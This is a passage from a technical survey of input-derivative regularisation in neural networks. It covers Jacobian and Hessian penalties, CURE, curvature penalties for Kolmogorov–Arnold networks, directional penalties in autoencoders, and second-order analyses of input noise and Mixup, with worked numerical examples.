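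On MNIST, a network with hyperbolic-tangent units had a test error of 1.82% without regularisation, 1.31% with the Jacobian penalty and 1.19% with both the penalty and noise. On USPS, a smaller set of handwritten digits, the errors were 5.74%, 4.85% and 4.6%. Adding the noise therefore meant 12 fewer errors on the 10,000 MNIST test images and about 5 fewer on the 2,007 USPS test images. The report gives no measure of how much the results varied over repeated runs, so this is weak evidence that penalising curvature helps when the Jacobian is already penalised.

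Random estimates of the Hessian norm are also very noisy. In the example, a single draw of ‖Hv‖² has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 15. When one direction accounts for nearly all the curvature, the standard deviation is about 1.4 times the mean. Averaging over a batch reduces the noise, as it does for the Jacobian.

### Choosing the direction

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, replace the random direction with one in which they expect the curvature to be high. Their method, CURE, penalises the curvature of the loss rather than of the logits. They penalise curvature because a curved loss can reach the threshold for an error in a shorter step. If the loss must rise by 1 and starts with slope 1, a linear loss needs a step of length 1, while a loss with second derivative 4 needs a step of only 0.5.

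They first measured the eigenvalues of the loss's input Hessian, which are its curvatures along 3,072 mutually perpendicular directions. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, only a few were large, so a random direction would mostly miss the directions of high curvature. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input was much closer to the direction of largest curvature. The cosine of the angle between the two averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions, and rose to 0.90 after the network was fine-tuned on adversarial examples.

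CURE computes its penalty in three steps:

1. Compute the loss-input gradient ∇ℓ(x), replace each entry by its sign, and scale the result to length 1. This gives z.
2. Compute the gradient again at x + hz, where h is a fixed step size.
3. Add γ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² to the loss. The coefficient γ absorbs the division by h².

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied this penalty to already trained networks for 20 more epochs (passes through the training set). They raised h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and set γ to 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for a larger network. By their count, the penalty takes two backward passes, while adversarial training with a strong attack takes around ten. An estimate of the full Frobenius norm, from 100 random vectors per image, also fell during training, so penalising one direction reduced curvature more generally.

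The units of h matter for reproducing the method. The paper states that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, a step of h = 1.5 spread evenly over 3,072 inputs changes each by only 0.03. If pixel values instead run from 0 to 1, the same step equals about 7 levels out of 255, close to the 8-level attacks in the paper's CIFAR-10 tests. The 0-to-1 scale fits better with the paper's stated aim of measuring curvature over a neighbourhood of the image rather than at a point.

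Cui, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing and Improving Jacobian and Hessian Regularization*, search for the direction of largest curvature instead of guessing it, and penalise the spectral norm of the Hessian. They use the Lanczos algorithm, which finds the best combination of all the vectors computed during the search. Power iteration also works, as it does for the Jacobian, but it keeps only the most recent vector and so usually needs more matrix-vector products. In the two-input example, Lanczos needs only two products for an exact answer, because two vectors span the plane. Their implementation runs the search in parallel, and they report that their method beat the earlier Jacobian and Hessian penalties under a 20-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

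They also allow targets other than zero. One can penalise the norm of A − A₀ instead of the norm of A, where A is a Jacobian or Hessian and A₀ is any matrix that can be multiplied by a vector from either side with little computation. The target A₀ may depend on A. For a network with as many outputs as inputs, choosing A₀ = Jᵀ pushes the Jacobian J towards symmetry, which it must have for the outputs to be the gradient of a single energy function.

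A second choice sets A₀ to the diagonal matrix containing the row sums of A. This pushes a square matrix A towards a diagonal one, so that each input affects the output independently of the others. For the Hessian with rows (2, 2) and (2, 0), the row sums are 4 and 2, so A − A₀ has rows (−2, 2) and (2, −2). Its squared Frobenius norm is 16, while the squared off-diagonal entries of A sum to 8. Cui and colleagues prove that for an N × N matrix the off-diagonal sum lies between 1/N of the squared norm and the squared norm, so driving the norm to zero makes every off-diagonal entry zero.

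### Why an exact penalty does nothing in a ReLU network

The Hessian of a ReLU network's logits with respect to the input is zero at almost every input. An exact penalty on this Hessian is therefore also zero, and so is its gradient with respect to the weights, so adding the penalty to the loss does not affect training, whatever the coefficient.

A finite-difference estimate can be nonzero where the exact second derivative is 0, because it compares slopes at two separate points. Take f(x) = 5 ReLU(x − 1) and a training input at 0.9, where the exact second derivative is 0. With a step of 0.2, the slope changes from 0 to 5, so the estimate is 5/0.2 = 25. With a step of 0.05, the second point is at 0.95, where the slope is still 0, so the estimate is 0. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues prefer a finite step partly because it can detect nearby changes in slope that the exact second derivative misses.

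Halving the step size therefore doubles the average squared estimate over the data, whereas for a smooth function the average would approach a limit as the step shrank. Half as many inputs have a step that crosses a given kink, but the squared estimate quadruples for each one that still does. The penalty also acts only on the size of the kink. In the example, the penalty's derivative is non-zero with respect to the factor 5 but zero with respect to the kink's position.

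A smooth activation makes the exact Hessian usable again, and Cui and colleagues use Softplus in their experiments for this reason. Softplus can be written as log(1 + exp(βt))/β, which approaches ReLU as β increases. As β goes from 1 to 10, its second derivative at t = 0, which is β/4, rises from 0.25 to 2.5, but at t = 1 the second derivative falls from about 0.2 to 0.0005. The penalty therefore has a noticeable effect at fewer inputs as the activation gets closer to ReLU.

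The smooth activation has to be in place before training. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared changing the activation before and after training, using a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Validation accuracy was 77% with ReLU and 75% when the network trained with a smooth activation from the start. Replacing ReLU with the smooth activation after training reduced accuracy to 10%, which is chance level.

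Penalising the exact Hessian of the loss affects a ReLU network, but it does not penalise the network's second derivatives, because that Hessian contains only first derivatives of the network. Like the loss-input gradient, the Hessian shrinks when the network becomes more confident. For a linear network with the Jacobian and probabilities of the two-input example, its Frobenius norm is 0.5, and multiplying the logits by 200 reduces it to 0.0002.

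*KANs need curvature* (Bagrow, 2026) points out that something similar happens with squared error. The Hessian of (f − y)² is 2(f − y)∇²f + 2∇f∇fᵀ, and the first term vanishes at a perfect fit. A penalty on the loss's curvature then reduces to a penalty on the gradient of f.

Rifai, Glorot and colleagues also tried ReLU units, which seemed to benefit less from the added noise than from the Jacobian penalty alone. This may be partly because a ReLU network's Hessian is zero within each linear region, so noise in the penalty has a curvature effect only when it moves an input into another region.

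### Language models

Jukić (2025), in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, penalises first and second derivatives together during fine-tuning, in a method called JacHess. Words are discrete, so JacHess takes derivatives with respect to the vectors that a language model uses to represent them. It penalises the norms of each layer's Jacobian and Hessian with respect to the vectors that layer receives, at intermediate layers as well as at the output. It estimates these norms from products with random vectors.

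Each layer has its own coefficient, and the best scheme Jukić found sets it in proportion to how smooth the layer's representations are before fine-tuning. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, JacHess made Transformer models less sensitive to small changes in the word vectors and to the masking of whole words. It also improved accuracy on new data relative to similar regularisers, and made the models' stated confidence match their accuracy more closely. Because the method always applies both penalties, these gains cannot be credited to the Hessian term alone.

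### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), each connection applies its own learned function of one variable, and each unit sums its inputs. Researchers use KANs partly because they can plot and interpret these functions. Bagrow observes that the functions often oscillate wildly even when the network fits well, and that the standard KAN penalty cannot prevent this because it depends only on the functions' average size.

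Each function is a mixture, α SiLU(x) + β Σᵢ cᵢBᵢ(x), where SiLU is a fixed smooth activation and the Bᵢ are overlapping bumps along a grid. Bagrow's penalty for one connection is

Σᵢ β²(cᵢ₊₁ − 2cᵢ + cᵢ₋₁)² + 0.443 α²

The bracket is a discrete second derivative. The coefficients 1, 2, 3, 4 give zero, whereas 1, 3, 2, 4 give (−3)² + 3² = 18. The number 0.443 is the integral of SiLU's squared second derivative. Computing the penalty requires no input or backward pass to the input, so it adds almost no computation and covers the whole grid rather than only the training points.

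Bagrow tested the penalty on 14 physics formulas with five random seeds each. The penalised networks had the lowest total curvature on all 14, with reductions of between 18% and about ninefold compared with no penalty. Accuracy suffered somewhat more than the paper's summary suggests. Median test error was higher than without a penalty on nine formulas, lower on four and equal on one, and it more than doubled on one formula. The benefit was clearer when the grid was very fine. With 200 grid intervals and one common optimiser, the error on a test function was about 0.5 without the penalty and 0.001 with it.

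A composition of functions can curve sharply even when each function has a small second derivative. The second derivative of g(h(x)) is g″(h)(h′)² + g′(h)h″, so a steep h amplifies the curvature of g. If g(z) = z² and h(x) = x, the composition has second derivative 2. Changing h to 10x raises it to 200, but a penalty on the second derivatives of g and h separately can stay the same, because h″ is zero in both cases.

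Bagrow proves that the penalty bounds the average squared Hessian of the whole network, up to a constant, and argues that the coefficient of the penalty can absorb this constant. But the constant contains the slopes of the other layers, which change during training, and the cube of the grid size, which is 8 million for 200 intervals. Weighting each connection by those slopes lowered the mean test error from 0.026 to 0.012 over ten seeds, but it made the penalty depend on the data again.

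### Directional penalties in an autoencoder

Osipov (2026), in *On Geometry Regularization in Autoencoder Reduced-Order Models with Latent Neural ODE Dynamics*, used derivative penalties to speed up a physical simulation. An encoder compresses a grid of 1,024 values into a code of 16 numbers, a second network predicts how the code evolves over time, and a decoder D turns the predicted code back into a grid. A decoder that stretches small differences between codes will magnify errors in the prediction. Osipov tried two penalties to prevent this, both using a random unit vector v in the space of codes. The directional gain penalty is

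E(‖J(z)v‖ − 1)²

where z is a code and J is the decoder's Jacobian. Unlike the penalties above, it pulls the stretching factor towards 1 rather than 0. The directional curvature penalty is

E‖(J(z + εv)v − J(z)v)/ε‖²

with a small step ε. It approximates the squared second directional derivative of the decoder along v. This is less than the full Hessian product measures. For a single output with Hessian diag(1, −1), the second derivative along (1, 1) is zero even though Hv is not.

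Osipov trained two autoencoders per method, matched the autoencoders for reconstruction error, and then trained 16 prediction networks on each. Both penalties had the intended effect on the decoder but made the predictions worse.

| | No penalty | Gain penalty | Curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder gain | 3.38 | 1.02 | 1.57 |
| Error in the predicted code | 1.16 | 4.22 | 3.43 |
| Change in mean relative error of the decoded prediction | – | +0.028 | +0.024 |
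| Change in maximum relative error | – | +0.035 | +0.028 |

The code errors are larger partly because the codes themselves are on a larger scale. A decoder with a smaller gain needs codes that lie further apart to produce the same range of grids, so the same relative error is a larger number. Multiplying each code error by the decoder's gain gives roughly 3.9 without a penalty, 4.3 with the gain penalty and 5.4 with the curvature penalty. The scale of the codes doesn't affect the decoded predictions, which were also worse with the penalties. Osipov argues that the penalties produce codes whose evolution is harder to learn. Consistent with this, the learned dynamics were less well conditioned, meaning that their response varied more between directions. With only two autoencoders per method, the result may not extend far beyond this simulation.

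### The cost in practice

Mehrpanah and colleagues studied attribution maps, which use the input gradient to show which pixels influenced a prediction, and which change abruptly where the input curvature is high. They found that training a ResNet-50 and a vision Transformer on Imagenette took about four times as long with explicit penalties as without. Their "explicit curvature regularization" penalises the squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct class. This is Drucker and Le Cun's penalty on the first derivative, so the fourfold slowdown was not measured with a Hessian penalty. The slowdown is also well above the factor of 1.3 to 2 that Hoffman and colleagues observed for their Jacobian penalty on smaller images. A penalty on exact Hessian-vector products requires a further differentiation and would presumably take even longer.

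In the same experiments, a larger learning rate without any penalty made the maps about as stable as the explicit penalty did. On a scale where higher means less stable, the ResNet-50 scored 0.61 with ordinary training, 0.11 with the explicit penalty and 0.10 with the larger learning rate.

### Third derivatives and beyond

None of the explicit penalties above targets third or higher derivatives, and the classifier experiments go no further than the Hessian. One obstacle is that the third derivative of a single logit has d³ entries, about 29 billion for a CIFAR-10 image, and each further order multiplies that number by 3,072.

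Higher derivatives are manageable to compute along one direction. Taylor-mode automatic differentiation replaces every number in the forward pass with the first few coefficients of a polynomial in a, the distance along the direction. For x₁²x₂ at (1, 1) along (1, 1), both inputs become 1 + a. Squaring the first gives 1 + 2a + a², and multiplying by the second gives 1 + 3a + 3a² + a³. Multiplying the coefficients of a, a² and a³ by 1, 2 and 6 gives the first, second and third directional derivatives, which are 3, 6 and 6. The work grows roughly with the square of the order, whereas with repeated ordinary differentiation it grows exponentially. Penalising these derivatives would still require a backward pass to the weights.

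The choice of activation is a harder problem. In a ReLU network, the second and higher derivatives of the logits are zero almost everywhere. Softplus has nonzero higher derivatives, but the largest third derivative of a single unit grows as β², from 0.1 at β = 1 to 9.6 at β = 10. The few inputs close to a kink would therefore dominate a high-order penalty.

A finite difference with a large step already includes some higher-order information, because over a distance h the slope changes by h f″ + (h²/2) f‴ + … For example, the first three derivatives of sin⁴(πx) are zero at the training inputs, but a step of 0.25 from x = 0 changes the slope by 3.14, which gives an estimated curvature of 12.6. CURE and the estimate in *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder* therefore penalise a mixture of orders unless the step is very small, and neither controls the orders separately. Zou and colleagues' analysis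 of Mixup, by contrast, has a separate term for each order.

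## How input noise and Mixup produce derivative terms in the loss

The penalties so far all require the software to compute input derivatives or estimate them by comparing gradients. Derivatives also enter the loss whenever training moves the inputs at random. If a network trains on x + ξ instead of x, where ξ is a random displacement, its average loss depends on how the network behaves around x, which a Taylor expansion describes using the derivatives at x. Mixup also displaces inputs, but it moves them towards other training examples and changes the labels too, so ordinary noise is a simpler way to see where the derivative terms come from.

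### Small random noise

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out what noise does to the squared error ½(f − y)². Suppose the entries of ξ are uncorrelated, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. To second order, f(x + ξ) is f + ∇f·ξ + ½ξᵀHξ, where H is the input Hessian and all derivatives are taken at x. Substituting this into the loss and keeping terms up to second order gives

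½(f − y)² + (f − y)∇f·ξ + ½(∇f·ξ)² + ½(f − y)ξᵀHξ

Averaging over the noise removes the second term, because ξ has mean zero. In the last two terms, the product ξᵢξⱼ averages to σ² when i = j and to zero otherwise. The average loss is therefore

½(f − y)² + ½σ²‖∇f‖² + ½σ²(f − y) tr H

where tr H, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of H. The middle term is a Jacobian penalty whose coefficient is set by the noise level. The last term involves curvature, and the prediction error multiplies it. (Bishop's printed formula has an extra factor of ½ on the curvature term, which does not affect his later argument.)

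For f(x) = x² at x = 1, the slope and the second derivative are both 2. If the label is 1, the error is zero and the noise adds 2σ² to the loss. If the label is 4, the error is −3, so the curvature term is −3σ² and the noise lowers the loss by σ². This happens because x² curves upwards, so noise raises the average output from 1 to 1 + σ², which is closer to 4. With upward curvature, the curvature term lowers the loss where the network predicts too little and raises it where the network predicts too much. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues warn that this term could encourage very high curvature if the errors are positive or negative on average. Bishop considered the whole expression unsuitable as an explicit penalty because the curvature term can become arbitrarily negative.

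He argued, however, that the curvature term can be dropped. With unlimited data, many labels occur at each input, and the network that minimises the squared error predicts their average. If 70% of the labels at some x are 1 and the rest are 0, the best prediction is 0.7. The errors are −0.3 and 0.7, which average to zero across the labels. Small noise moves the best prediction by an amount proportional to σ², so the curvature term at the minimum is proportional to σ⁴, leaving only the squared Jacobian norm. The argument applies at the minimum and assumes a network flexible enough to reach it.

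Bishop also concluded that the same function minimises both losses, but this is not true to the accuracy he states. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a line and the label is always x². A network trained with noise sees the input u = x + ξ with the label x², and its best prediction is the average of x² over the inputs that could have produced u, which is u² + σ². Minimising the squared error plus ½σ² times the squared slope instead gives x² + 2σ², which is twice the shift. Restoring the curvature term corrects this because, although the term is nearly zero at the minimum, its derivative with respect to the network's function f is not, and that derivative affects where the minimum lies.

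For a classifier with one logit f, where p is the probability of the positive class, the same steps applied to the cross-entropy loss give

½σ² [p(1 − p)‖∇f‖² + (p − y) tr H]

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.0099 at p = 0.99. The penalty is therefore much weaker when the network is confident, as is the explicit penalty on the loss-input gradient.

With Gaussian noise, the odd orders of the expansion average to zero, so the next terms after second order are proportional to σ⁴. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues show that the squared norm of the Hessian first appears in these terms. In the x² example it contributes 1.5σ⁴, which at σ = 0.1 is 0.00015, compared with 0.02 from the squared slope. Input noise therefore penalises the size of the curvature only weakly, so Rifai and colleagues instead put the noise inside a Jacobian penalty, where the squared Hessian norm enters at order σ².

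In their experiments, plain noise did almost as well as the explicit Jacobian penalty. Test error with noise was 0.02 percentage points higher on MNIST and the same on USPS. The second-order account predicts this, although two methods can reach the same accuracy for different reasons. The account describes an average over many noise draws, but training usually makes one draw per example at each step, so the term (f − y)∇f·ξ does not cancel within a step and adds randomness to the weight updates.

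### Aiming the noise

The noise need not be equal in all directions. If ξ has covariance matrix Σ, then ‖∇f‖² becomes ∇fᵀΣ∇f and tr H becomes tr(ΣH) in the same calculation. Derivatives are therefore penalised more in directions with more noise, and not at all in directions without noise.

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, use this to discourage shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, if all the waterbirds in a set of bird photographs were photographed over water, the background would be a shortcut. Their method, SITAR, first compresses each image into a code with an autoencoder designed to put separate factors, such as colour and shape, in separate coordinates. It then measures the correlation cᵢ between each coordinate i and the label, and adds noise to that coordinate with standard deviation s|cᵢ|,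 where s is a fixed scale. Because the penalty scales with the noise variance, a coordinate with correlation 0.9 receives 81 times the weight of one with correlation 0.1.

SITAR also penalises the squared change in the logits caused by the noise. To second order, this adds

s² Σᵢ cᵢ² ‖Jᵢ‖²

where Jᵢ is column i of the Jacobian with respect to the code. Unlike the terms that come from the cross-entropy loss, this one can't be negative and does not fade as the network becomes confident.

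Pal and colleagues tested SITAR on coloured MNIST digits, training networks to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. When colour matched the label in 90% of training images and the test images reversed this relationship, ordinary training scored 27.3% and SITAR 71.5%. When colour matched the label in every training image, the scores were 0% and 70.3%. Adding equal noise to all coordinates did not help, so the direction of the noise mattered. When colour carried no information, SITAR lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 74.4% to 68.8%.

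The method relies on shortcuts correlating more strongly with the label than legitimate features do, which is not guaranteed. One standard version of the colour test is built to meet this condition, with colour matching the label 90% of the time and shape only 75%. The result on tissue images from hospitals absent from the training data was also less clear. Accuracy was 83.3% against 81.6%, but SITAR's score varied by about two points between runs.

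The small-noise theory may not cover these experiments either, because some of the tests used large noise. The colour coordinate had a correlation of about 0.72, so its noise had a standard deviation of about 0.72 in the tests with s = 1. For comparison, the autoencoder pushes each coordinate of the code towards a standard deviation of 1 across images.

### Mixup as a step towards another example

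Mixup blends the labels as well as the inputs, so the derivation for noise doesn't apply directly. In *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) first remove the blended labels. Their Lemma 3.1 covers losses of the form h(f) − yf, where h is any twice-differentiable function. The logistic loss (cross-entropy with a single logit) has this form, with h(f) = log(1 + exp(f)). Squared error does too, apart from a term that doesn't depend on the network.

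**Replace the blended label with a random one.** The loss is linear in the label. At a blended input x̃ it therefore satisfies

ℓ(x̃, λy + (1 − λ)y′) = λℓ(x̃, y) + (1 − λ)ℓ(x̃, y′)

The right-hand side is the average loss when the input is still blended but a Bernoulli draw picks a single label, y with probability λ and y′ otherwise. For example, if the logit at the blended input is 1, the loss is 0.313 for label 1 and 1.313 for label 0. With probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the average is 0.75 × 0.313 + 0.25 × 1.313 = 0.563, which is also the loss for the blended label 0.75. Ferenc Huszár had already pointed out in *mixup: Data-Dependent Data Augmentation* (2017) that Mixup can be rewritten without blending labels.

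**Work out which weights go with the chosen label.** Mixup draws λ first and the label second, but Bayes' rule allows the reverse order. A large λ makes it more likely that the draw picks y, so among the cases where it does, large values of λ are more common. If λ originally has a Beta(α, α) distribution, in these cases it has a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution. At α = 1, the originally flat density becomes 2λ. The cases where the draw picks y′ are the same cases with the two examples swapped, and Mixup draws every pair in both orders. The Mixup loss is therefore exactly the average of

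ℓ(x + a(r − x), y)

where r is a random training input, y is the unchanged label of x, and the mixing distance a = 1 − λ has a Beta(α, α + 1) distribution.

In this form Mixup is ordinary training with displaced inputs, but the displacement differs from Bishop's noise in two ways. On average it points from x towards the mean of the training inputs, whereas Bishop's noise averages to zero. It can also be large. At α = 1, a exceeds one half in a quarter of the draws, which puts the input closer to r than to x even though it still carries the label of x.

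**Expand in a.** With v = r − x and a single logit f, the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to a, at a = 0, are

(h′(f) − y) ∇f·v and h″(f)(∇f·v)² + (h′(f) − y) vᵀHv

For the logistic loss, h′ is the probability p and h″ is p(1 − p). Multiplying these derivatives by a and a²/2 and averaging over a, r and the training examples gives three terms to add to the ERM loss:

R₁ = E[a] × the average of (p − y) ∇f·(x̄ − x)

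R₂ = ½E[a²] × the average of p(1 − p) ∇fᵀS∇f

R₃ = ½E[a²] × the average of (p − y) E[vᵀHv]

Here x̄ is the mean training input, and S is the average of vvᵀ over the choice of r. The matrix S equals the covariance matrix of the training inputs plus (x̄ − x)(x̄ − x)ᵀ, so it depends on both the spread of the data and where x lies relative to the mean.

R₂ corresponds to the squared-Jacobian term in the noise derivation and R₃ to the curvature term, but R₁ has no counterpart there. Since (p − y)∇f is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, R₁ measures how the loss changes, to first order, as an input moves towards the mean of the data. With several classes, p(1 − p) becomes the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ, and R₃ becomes a sum over the logits, with each logit's term weighted by its error.

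The coefficients depend on the average of a, which is α/(2α + 1), and the average of a², which is half that. At α = 1 these averages are 1/3 and 1/6, and at α = 0.2 they are about 0.14 and 0.07.

The lemma's remainder contains everything else and becomes negligible compared with a² as a goes to zero. Lowering α does not make this remainder relatively smaller, because it makes substantial blends rarer without shortening them. The average of a³ is 0.3 times the average of a at α = 1, and the ratio rises to a third as α goes to zero. The lemma also assumes that f is twice differentiable, which a ReLU network is not. For such a network, R₃ is zero almost everywhere, but many displacements cross borders between the network's linear regions.

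### A two-point example

Suppose the training set consists of x = 1 with label 1 and x = −1 with label 0. The network is f(x) = 2x, the loss is logistic, and α = 1. The two points are mirror images, so calculating the terms at x = 1 is enough.

There the logit is 2 and p is 0.881, so the ERM loss is −log 0.881 = 0.127. The error p − y is −0.119. The mean input is 0, so moving to the mean changes the input by −1 and the logit by −2. This gives

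R₁ = ⅓ × (−0.119) × (−2) = 0.079

For R₂, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.105 and the squared slope is 4. The random partner is x itself half the time, with squared distance 0, and the other point half the time, with squared distance 4, so S = 2. Hence

R₂ = ½ × ⅙ × 0.105 × 4 × 2 = 0.070

R₃ is zero because f is linear. The approximate Mixup loss is 0.127 + 0.079 + 0.070, which comes to 0.276.

Integrating over a gives the exact loss. When x is mixed with itself, the loss is 0.127. When x is mixed with the other point, the input is 1 − 2a and the average loss over a is 0.512. The mean of the two is 0.320, so Mixup adds 0.193 to the ERM loss. R₁ and R₂ account for 0.149 of this increase, or a little over three quarters.

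### How these terms differ from a Jacobian penalty

A Jacobian-norm penalty treats all input directions alike, while R₁ and R₂ depend only on directions in which the training data vary. If we add a second input to the example that is always zero, and change the network to f(x) = 2x₁ + 100x₂, the squared norm of the Jacobian rises from 4 to 10,004. The exact Mixup loss stays at 0.320 because every blend also has x₂ = 0, so Mixup does not penalise the network's sensitivity to x₂.

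Unlike a squared norm, R₁ and R₃ can also be negative. Reversing the slope in the example to f(x) = −2x makes the network misclassify both points, so moving either input towards the mean improves its prediction. R₁ becomes −0.587, R₂ stays at 0.070, and the exact loss falls from 2.127 under ERM to 1.653 under Mixup.

Even when the network is right, a negative pull from R₁ can cancel the penalty in R₂. For the same two points with squared error and the network f(x) = ½ + wx, the terms are

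R₁ = w/6 − w²/3 and R₂ = w²/6

ERM finds the perfect fit, w = ½. At that slope, the derivative of R₂ is 1/6, which favours a smaller slope, but the derivative of R₁ is −1/6. The two cancel, so Mixup also chooses w = ½, although R₂ alone would reduce the slope. *On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that Mixup does not change the solution of linear least-squares regression with an intercept. A linear model's error on a blend of two points is the same blend of its errors on those points, so a flatter line gains nothing.

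For a ReLU network without biases, trained on inputs with mean zero, R₁ depends only on the network's scores at the training points, so it is not really a penalty on derivatives. Since f(x) = J(x)x and x̄ = 0, ∇f·(x̄ − x) equals −f(x), and R₁ becomes E[a] times the average of (y − p)f(x). Two such networks with the same scores have the same R₁ even if their Jacobians differ.

R₁ and R₃ are weighted by the network's error, p − y, and R₂ by its uncertainty, p(1 − p), so all three shrink as the network becomes confident and correct. If the slope in the logistic example rises from 2 to 10, the approximate Mixup loss falls to 0.001, while the exact loss rises to 0.458. At the training points, the steep network is almost certain and the loss is almost flat, so its derivatives there contain hardly any information about the blends in between. On blends that fall on the other side of zero from x,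 the network is confidently wrong about x's label.

This changes which network minimises the loss. The approximate loss keeps falling towards zero as the slope grows, so minimising it would make the slope infinite, as ERM would, whereas the exact Mixup loss is lowest at a slope of about 3.5. In this example, R₁ and R₂ describe the direction of Mixup's effect at a moderate slope but don't explain why Mixup limits confidence.

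Zhang, Deng and colleagues also give a simpler formula for linear classifiers on data with mean zero, which they use to bound the generalisation gap. It replaces R₁ and R₂ with one penalty proportional to θᵀΣθ, where θ contains the weights and Σ is now the covariance of the data. They derive it by dividing each blended input by λ, arguing that scaling the data doesn't change the predictions. But scaling an input changes its logistic loss even when the predicted class stays the same. The resulting coefficient, the average of a²/(1 − a)², is also infinite for any α up to 1. That range includes the value of 1 that Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 in the original Mixup paper and the values they recommended for ImageNet.

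### Expanding around shrunken points

Carratino and colleagues start from the same loss but expand it around different points. They keep the blended labels and use the symmetry of Mixup to assign each blend to the nearer of its two originals. The weight on that original, θ, therefore lies between ½ and 1. When α = 1, θ is uniform over this range, with mean θ̄ = 0.75.

For a given training example, the average blended input and label are

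x̃ = x̄ + θ̄(x − x̄), ỹ = ȳ + θ̄(y − ȳ)

where ȳ is the average label. Both lie on the way from the original to the mean. In the two-point example the inputs shrink from ±1 to ±0.75, and the labels move from 1 and 0 to 0.875 and 0.125. Every actual blend differs from this average by a displacement δ in the input and ε in the label, both with mean zero. Theorem 1 of the paper states that the Mixup loss is exactly the average loss on the shrunken data with these displacements added. The displacements are correlated, because the same θ and the same partner determine both.

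The shrunken labels amount to label smoothing, an established technique that moves a fixed share of the label from the correct class to the others. With ten equally common classes and α = 1, the correct class gets 0.775 and each of the others 0.025. For linear classifiers, Carratino and colleagues prove that this smoothing sets a lower bound on the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. The bound is θ̄ times the average entropy without smoothing plus (1 − θ̄) times the entropy of the class frequencies. In the ten-class example, if the average entropy without smoothing is 0.1, the bound is 0.65.

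Theorem 2 expands the loss to second order around the shrunken data. Because the labels move too, the expansion contains a term for the interaction between δ and ε. In the two-point example, the calculation with f(x) = 2x is as follows:

- The loss at the shrunken points, where the logit is 1.5 and the label 0.875, is 0.389.
- The variance of δ is 5/48, so the squared-slope term is ½ × 0.149 × 4 × 5/48 = 0.031.
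- The covariance of δ and ε is 5/96, and the interaction term is minus the slope times this covariance, or −0.104.

The total is 0.316, close to the exact value of 0.320. The interaction makes the largest difference here, and it lowers the loss. It would be zero if Mixup displaced the labels independently of the inputs.

Carratino and colleagues complete the square to combine the squared-slope term and the interaction into a penalty on the distance between the network's Jacobian and a target Jacobian, plus a negative term. With squared error, the target is the Jacobian of a linear regression fitted to the training data, with extra weight on the current example. In the two-point example, this target is ½, the slope of the line through the two labelled points. With the logistic loss, the target is ½ divided by p(1 − p), which is about 3.35 when f(x) = 2x, so the penalty pulls the slope up.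 On this account, Mixup favours networks whose outputs change as a good linear model's would, while an ordinary Jacobian penalty favours networks whose outputs do not change at all. There is also a second-derivative term weighted by the error, like R₃, which they left out when training on the approximate loss because it made training unstable.

Both approximations can now be compared with the exact loss at several slopes.

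| Slope | ERM loss | Zhang, Deng and colleagues | Carratino and colleagues | Exact Mixup loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 1.610 | 1.649 | 1.653 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.276 | 0.316 | 0.320 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.420 | 0.458 |

Carratino and colleagues' version remains usable at a slope of 10 because their softened label of 0.875 penalises confident predictions even without the derivative terms. Their approximate loss is lowest at a slope of about 4, near the true optimum of 3.5. Their displacements are also shorter, since each blend is assigned to the nearer of its two originals. Zhang, Deng and colleagues' formula is simpler and easier to use in proofs, such as their bound on adversarial loss, but their expansion discards the terms that contain the label smoothing.

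The account in terms of shrunken data also suggests a change at test time. If the network learned from inputs and labels that had moved towards their means, one should shrink the test inputs in the same way and then undo the shrinkage in the output:

prediction = ȳ(1 − 1/θ̄) + f(x̄ + θ̄(x − x̄))/θ̄

For balanced classes, the correction to the output divides the logits by θ̄, which makes the network more confident again. Carratino and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with α = 0.5. Accuracy rose only from 77.66% to 77.80%, but the test cross-entropy loss fell from 0.948 to 0.885. On ImageNet images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 47.2%. For a ReLU network without biases, trained on data with mean zero, shrinking the input and enlarging the output cancel, so the predicted class doesn't change.

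### Other ways of mixing

The same expansion applies to other methods that combine training images. *A Unified Analysis of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation* (2022) shows that, to second order, they all add terms in the input gradients and Hessians to the loss, with coefficients that depend on how the method mixes. CutMix, for instance, pastes a rectangle from one image into another, so the displacement is x′ − x inside the rectangle and zero outside it. The derivative terms therefore concern groups of neighbouring pixels that change together. The pixels inside the rectangle move all the way to their new values, so the steps are not small. The paper uses the analysis to design two hybrids of Mixup and CutMix, HMix and GMix, and reports that both outperformed the two originals.

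Mixing can also leave the label alone. *S²-FracMix* (2026) blends fractal patterns into the regions of an image that matter most to the network's prediction. Its second-order term is

(λ²/6) × the average of tr(HΣ)

where λ is here the maximum strength of the pattern, H is the Hessian of the loss, and Σ is the covariance of the perturbation, which is zero outside the chosen regions. The paper calls this a stability penalty, but like the curvature term in Bishop's expansion it can be negative, because the Hessian of a network's loss can have negative eigenvalues.

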